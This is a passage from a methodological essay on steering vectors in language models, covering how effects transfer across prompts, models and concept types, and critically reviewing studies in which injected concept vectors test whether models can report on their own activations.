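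On the whole, the vectors transferred well. Datasets that were easy to steer before the change were mostly easy to steer after it, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Steering was weaker on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the datasets, so it would be the same even if every effect had shrunk by half.

The effect transferred somewhat less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the share of the effect that survived was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. These correlations are weak, but they are a concern for anyone who wants a vector to produce behaviour that the model would not normally show.

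Changing the prompts used to build the vector matters less for the average effect, as a comparison of seven prompt types showed in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). The vectors did differ in direction, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across prompt types. Each vector came from 250 examples, so sampling error can't explain cosines near the bottom of that range.

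Steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. Results in the invented study vary by a similar amount, since a normal distribution with a mean of 12 and a variance of 600 puts 31% of them below zero.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Braun and colleagues used one of the same models, the same layer and datasets from the same source. The two results could therefore share the same peculiarities. For this reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) recommends that a replication use a new sample of stimuli, often a larger one. Both steering studies also measured choices between fixed answers, which Frising and Balcells found easier to shift than open-ended writing.

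### Transfer between models

A study of one model has a sample of one. If effects differ between models with a standard deviation of σg, a study of g independently chosen models has an extra term in its variance,

σg²/g

With a single model the researcher can't estimate this term, and adding concepts or prompts doesn't reduce it.

Tan and colleagues found evidence that the same datasets are easy to steer in different models. The rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. They also compared Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B on the original prompts and found high correlations for every pair of models. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But each behaviour had only one dataset, so the ease of steering could come from the behaviour or from how the questions present it. Testing two independently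 written datasets for the same behaviour would help to separate these explanations.

Other methods transferred less well. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with about 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had each used only a few models. The results show how much a steering result can depend on the model. They don't show how often concept vectors fail, because none of the three methods uses a difference in means between texts with and without a concept.

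Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to represent a task such as naming a country's capital. The researcher extracts a vector from the model's activations on prompts that contain worked examples. For a function vector, she averages the outputs of selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and adds the result to the activations on a new prompt without examples. For a task vector, she replaces the new prompt's activation at one layer with the activation from a prompt that had examples. If the method works, the model should do the task about as well as it does with examples in the prompt.

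Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation, and compared accuracy with the same model's accuracy given five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that passed each threshold.

| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
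| Task vectors, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues searched over layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads and took the highest score on 50 test items, so the scores are optimistic, since some are high by luck. Even so, about a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half of the five-example accuracy. Task vectors worked decently in all seven of the tested models that had at least 13 billion parameters. The further training that turns a base model into an assistant tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors.

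The third method, DoLa, works without adding a vector. It compares the next-token probabilities that the model would give at an early layer with those at the last layer, and favours the tokens whose probability rises most. The original study reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. When Da Silva and colleagues repeated the test on a set of questions about common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. It made no difference in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Of the other models, only Pythia improved appreciably. Testing many more questions on the first Llama models would have made a researcher more certain of the improvement there, but would not have revealed that most other models don't show it.

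Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the results to the models' size, architecture or training, so a researcher can't predict from a model's description whether a method will work. The number of models tested also overstates the effective sample size, because models from the same family share much of their design and training data.

### Differences between kinds of concept

The team's five traits are all of one kind, and the kind of concept can matter a great deal. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours from five categories. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the replies expressed the behaviour from 0 to 100. Bas and Novak compared these ratings with those for replies to a prompt that told the model to take on the role.

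| Category | Steering | Role in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, varied widely. Steering produced double spacing fairly well but often did worse than the prompt on capital letters.

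If the pattern holds, a study of five personality traits samples the category that is easiest to steer. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the evidence comes from a few categories in one model at one layer.

Despite their high scores, the steered replies were rated less coherent and less relevant than the prompted ones. Their average coherence was 49, compared with about 88 for the prompted replies, and their average relevance to the question was 44, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. The comparison leaves out the unsteered model, so a score of 90.8 doesn't show how much the vector added. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It gives 200 examples for each of 50 behaviours but a total of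 2,000, and it names two different Llama models as the source of the prompted replies. Such errors could explain a difference of two or three points, but they are unlikely to explain the large gap for public figures.

Bas and Novak found no relation between how well a vector steered and the gap between its positive and negative examples (r = −0.045 across the 50 behaviours), but Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger and more reliable when the examples were better separated. Braun and colleagues measured the gap relative to the spread within each group, which may account for the disagreement, because a wide gap doesn't separate the groups well if the examples within each group differ even more. Until someone compares both measures on the same behaviours, a researcher should test a new concept directly instead of predicting its steerability from the examples.

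### A larger sample of traits and models

The invented team now draws 50 traits at random from a published list of personality words. For each trait, it builds a vector from people matched for era and fame and tests it on a separate set of 20 prompts. The average effect is 6 points, half the original figure, perhaps because the first five traits were unusually easy to steer or because the new matching has removed some confounds. The 50 averages have a standard deviation of 11.2, so the standard error is 11.2/√50, or about 1.6, and the 95% interval is 6 ± 3.2.

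Steering therefore works on average for the traits on this list in this model. Part of the spread between traits is noise from using only 20 prompts per trait. This noise gives each trait's average an error of about 5 points. Removing it leaves a standard deviation of √(11.2² − 5²), or 10 points, between traits. If the effects are roughly normal, steering moves about 27% of the traits on the list the wrong way.

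The team repeats the study in two models from other families and gets averages of 5 and 0.5 points. The mean across the three models is 3.8 points, and treating them as a random sample of models gives a 95% interval of 3.8 ± 7.3. The team can report that its vectors raise the average in two named models, but three models are too few to support a claim about language models in general.

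## A worked case, from 50 injected words to 821

One real line of steering research has gone through many of the same checks as the invented study. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added concept vectors for 50 words to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Other researchers then repeated the experiment with more words, other models and harder controls. They call noticing such a change introspection, meaning that a model can correctly report something about its own activations. Lindsey leaves open whether this involves anything like human self-awareness.

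### Fifty words in one prompt

To get a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Each vector therefore rests on one word in one prompt. That makes a split-half check impossible, and the vector may contain anything that sets this prompt apart from the others. The subtraction does cancel some unwanted properties, because nearly all the words on both lists are plural or uncountable nouns. Lindsey describes the 50 injected words as randomly selected, but they include dirigibles, kaleidoscopes and xylophones, so they are not representative of everyday English.

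He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the concept vector from just before the question to the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed detection and named the right concept. The model also had to claim detection before writing the concept word, because a steered model might otherwise infer the injection from its own text, for example after repeatedly mentioning bread.

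Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. If each word contributed one trial, the 95% interval for that rate is 11 to 33%. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence.

That interval doesn't account for the search for the best settings. But Lindsey also tried the same layer and strength on five more lists of 50: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model had some success on every list and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", so tuning alone doesn't explain the effect.

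Random vectors had no effect until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength he used for the words. Even then, the model detected only 9 of 100. This rate can't be compared directly with the 20% for words, because a success with a word also required naming it, and a random vector has no word to name. At strength 4, the model detected reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals, although the opposite of "bread minus the average word" has no obvious meaning. It reported detecting words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", in no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspected that these reports were made up.

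To test for a general tendency to say yes, he steered the model while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Steering did not produce more yes answers.

He also lists several limits: most trials fail, each experiment uses only one or a few prompts, and the vectors may represent something in the model other than the intended word. The prompt clearly affects the results. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the answer was yes 20% of the time without steering and 42% with it, and only 2 of 50 steered replies suggested that the model had identified the injected word.

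### The repeat with 821 words

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They kept the original 50 words and added 771 common nouns, chosen to cover a range of frequency and concreteness (the degree to which a word refers to something people can see or touch). They ran almost 88,000 trials, covering every combination of word, layer and strength.

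| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection, by layer | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept, by layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| Claimed detection without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

In Llama, the detection and naming rates both peaked at layer 30, where about 41% of the replies that claimed detection also named the right concept. In Qwen, detection peaked at layer 30 and naming at layer 70.

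The larger sample of words makes the averages much more precise. Drawing another 821 words would probably move Qwen's 53.9% by only 3 or 4 points, if most replies at that layer were coherent. The sample still includes only two models. The false-positive test became smaller, and its results are compatible with true false-positive rates of up to 10% in Qwen and 6% in Llama.

Some scoring choices raise the figures. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of the rates, and they accepted settings in which as few as 5% of replies were coherent, or about 41 of 821. For Llama, they kept only the strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. The judge was a language model instructed to be very lenient, so "cold" would count as correct for "snow". Even so, the two studies broadly agree, because the best naming rates of 13 to 14% lie inside the interval of 11 to 33%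 for Claude.

### Questions that should get a "no"

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with unrelated questions, using each model's ten most-detected words. This choice makes the test harder because these words are the most likely to produce a false "yes", whereas choosing words by past success usually inflates a result. Among the questions each model answered "no" when unsteered, only one per model showed a clear rise in "yes" answers. Steered Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, and steered Llama said snakes have eyelids 11.2% of the time.

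They then wrote questions much closer to the original, with the same announcement that the researcher would intervene on half of the trials. At layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel its hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies at that setting, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they used for the comparison, Qwen claimed to detect a real injection more often than it gave either of these answers. A tendency to say yes therefore doesn't explain the whole detection rate, but it could explain a good part of it, and the 20 unrelated questions would never have revealed that tendency.

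In another control, the steered model was given a transcript of the experiment with a different model and asked whether that model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, the steered model answered yes about the other model as often as about itself, so its reports about itself at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

At Qwen's early layers, however, the model said yes much more often about itself than about another model. In a previous version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model reads its own state instead of inferring it from other information. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, the detection rate at early layers fell too. A short prompt about another model produced far more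 yes answers than the long one, though often still significantly fewer than the original question about the model itself. The remaining gap supports direct access, but they are now less confident in that interpretation.

A control prompt and the prompt it controls for form a contrast pair, so they should differ only in the property under test, just like the examples behind a vector. The honesty team would break this rule if it compared a one-line question about the model's own conduct with a long story about someone else's. When two prompts differ in a second way, the researcher should also vary that property alone, as Lederman and Mahowald eventually did with length.

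### Apples and other wrong guesses

Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times. "Apple" accounted for 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%), followed by "dog" at 6.0%. Neither word was among the 821 that the researchers injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, although it makes up 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film subtitles.

Qwen's default preference for "apple" explains much of this. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the unsteered model to name a word, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. The figure for Llama was only 0.01%, so something else must make it say "apple" under steering, but they did not identify the cause. Lindsey had seen a hint of the same habit in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. It sometimes claimed to detect a thought when he had injected nothing, and the words it named most often were "apple" and "elephant".

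Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected words, averaging 4.06 on a five-point scale compared with 3.70. They were also more pleasant. Llama's wrong guesses were likewise more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words, and they were also more common, by 0.41 standard deviations.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the model knew what had been injected, its wrong guesses would be related to the injected word. This argument is weak because the judge counted any guess in the same area of meaning as correct, so a related guess would almost never be marked wrong. The huge share of "apple" guesses still shows that Qwen often falls back on a default, but the scoring partly explains why the wrong guesses are unrelated to the injected word.

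They have better evidence from three further experiments. In the first, they replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the word they were about to inject. In Qwen this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and neither model claimed detection in trials without an injection. In the second, they stopped steering before Qwen began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected word much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. In the third, they counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 at layer 35.

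This supports their view that models first detect a disturbance and identify its content later, helped by the vector's continuing push toward the word. But stopping the steering early did not significantly change how often the word appeared when the injection was at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where they consider the detection reports most credible. So information about the word must survive from the prompt at those layers, whether or not the model uses it to detect the injection.

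### Whether detection depends on word frequency

Lederman and Mahowald's frequency result covers only the words a model names when it guesses wrong. They don't report whether models detect common words more readily than rare ones. Qwen's ten most-detected words include "effect", "statement", "program" and "situation", and Llama's include "personality", "privilege" and "coincidence". Many of these are abstract, which fits the results in Claude. Because the pool consists mostly of common nouns, the top ten would look common even if frequency had no effect on detection.

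The 821 words are well suited to the missing test. A researcher could calculate each word's detection rate over all layers and strengths, then regress it on log frequency and concreteness together, since common words may also be more abstract. With 821 words, a correlation of 0.07 would be significant at the 5% level; with 50 words, it would have to reach 0.28. She should analyse naming separately, because a model's habit of guessing common words inflates the naming score for those words.

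There is some reason to expect a link. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divides 500 words tested in Gemma 3 27B into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. The direction between the two groups' average vectors promotes "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. The researchers interpret this direction as something like confidence. It may overlap with familiarity, but it could just as well reflect how definite a word's meaning is. They rule out vector length as the reason the model detected some words more often than others.

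This study of 500 words keeps the failures as a comparison group, so it can show how much the choice of word matters. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. A linear model using only the vectors explained 44% of the variation in detection rates between words. Detection therefore depends heavily on which vector the researcher adds, even though it only requires a "yes" from the model.

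### The 300 best words

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the open question with a task that needs no judge. The model sees ten labelled words and has to give the label of the one whose activation the researchers changed, or answer "none". They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a layer and strength, tried nearly every eligible English word in its vocabulary, kept the 3,000 words the model located best, tested those more thoroughly and kept the top 300.

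On new sets of labelled words, the models located injected concepts from a test sample of the top 300 in 44 to 66% of trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. Using new sets keeps lucky results in screening from inflating these rates, but it doesn't make the 300 concepts typical of the vocabulary. Suppose a model locates an injected concept 60% of the time for one concept in twenty and 5% of the time for the rest. Its average over the whole vocabulary would be below 8%, but a study of only the best concepts would report 60%. Zou and colleagues state that their results apply to the screened pool. Screening is reasonable for their main purpose, finding the parts of a model that produce a correct report, because they need cases in which the model succeeds.

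It causes more trouble in their comparison with random vectors. They injected 600 unscreened random directions of the same length and ran 180,000 trials per model, with digits as labels.

| Model | Correct position, screened words | Correct position, random directions | Any position named, random directions | Any position named, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.3% |
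| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 24.9% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.7% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to "*what* was injected", not just to the fact that something was. But they compare words selected for success with unselected random directions. A fair test would use unscreened words, or screen the random directions in the same way. They also took the layer and strength from a search that maximised accuracy for word vectors.

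The imbalance can't explain Gemma's result. A rate that rounds to 0.00% means fewer than nine correct answers in 180,000 trials. Each of the 600 random directions had 300 trials, so even the best was right less than 3% of the time. In Qwen, 0.84% is about 1,500 correct answers, which could in principle come from five directions that were right every time, and the score of each direction would show whether they did.

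Even the Gemma result supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it, because isotropic directions are a weak baseline. Directions from the main activation subspace would be a stricter comparison. The task also doesn't require the model to name the concept, so a correct answer shows that the model reacted to the vector and found its position, but not whether it had any access to the concept's meaning.

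### Random vectors that a model can locate

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could locate random vectors too. The researchers showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to all the words of one sentence, and asked which sentence they had altered. They used 19 concept words, without screening them for success, and ran an equal number of trials with random directions. When they injected the vectors at layer 6, the model was right 42.8% of the time for concept vectors and 32.6% for random ones, against 11.1% for guessing.

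The advantage for concepts is uncertain. The gap is about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points if all 540 trials of each kind were independent. The margin is probably wider, because the nine trials with each set of sentences share one vector. The sample of 19 words is also small.

This result may differ from the failure of random vectors in the ten-word task because that task offered "none" as an answer. With a random vector, Qwen and Gemma chose "none" in more than 95% of trials and Llama in about 75%. Rubin and colleagues forced a choice among the nine sentences. A model may carry information about where a disturbance occurred and still answer "none" when that option is available. The studies also used different models and layers, and changing a whole sentence is a larger intervention than changing one token.

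Rubin and colleagues also ran a version of the random-network control. With the injection at layer 0, a linear probe on an untrained network found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Part of the information is therefore available because of how such networks pass activations along. The model's own answers improved much later than the probe's. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was 98.3% accurate while the model's answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model reached 89.6%. The model needs training to report the location, but that information is easy to find, so success is weak evidence that a model can explain its reasoning.

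### What remains of the original conclusions

The basic effect held up with 821 words. Several models from different developers claim to notice an injection far more often when there is one than when there isn't. That is enough to show that the effect exists, and the original 50 words were already good evidence for it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that the effect persists when the prompt invites the model to discuss any concept it likes if it has noticed nothing. This counts against the idea that the model claims detection only as an excuse to talk about the injected word.

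The conclusion about which models can detect an injection has narrowed. In the same study, the base version of Gemma reported an injection about 42% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, false positives fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. False positives also rose when the researchers did not explain the experiment. Detecting whether an injection occurred therefore seems to depend on post-training and on the prompt, although OLMo's base model can already identify where it occurred when forced to choose.

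Correctly naming the injected concept has lost much of its value as evidence of introspection, because steering a model toward bread makes it likely to say "bread" anyway. Lindsey made this point himself and regarded the initial detection as the interesting part. Later work on Gemma supports him, finding that detection and naming depend mostly on different layers.

Researchers still dispute how much of the detection is a push toward "yes". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Godet found in 2025 that steering moved a Mistral model toward "yes" about as much on the injection question as on questions like whether 1 + 1 = 3, but later got above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers. In Zou and colleagues' summary, Hahami and colleagues also attribute part of the yes-or-no result to a general shift toward "yes". Their harder task, locating the altered sentence,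 avoids this bias, but locating tasks measure a different ability.

The disagreement about content is partly about terminology. The results in Gemma and the screened-word study show that detection depends on the vector. Lederman and Mahowald claim that the detection signal doesn't give the model information about what the vector means. Both can be true, just as a smoke alarm can react more readily to burning wood than to burning plastic without indicating which is on fire.

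Researchers still disagree about whether the model can also recognise the content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector during only the first part of a conversation and found that the model's stored activations could later distinguish the injected concept from others on a list. They interpret this as evidence of sensitivity to content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a vector can keep making a word more likely without the model recognising that anyone injected the vector. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs a question whose correct answer depends on the concept but is not a word the vector itself makes more likely.
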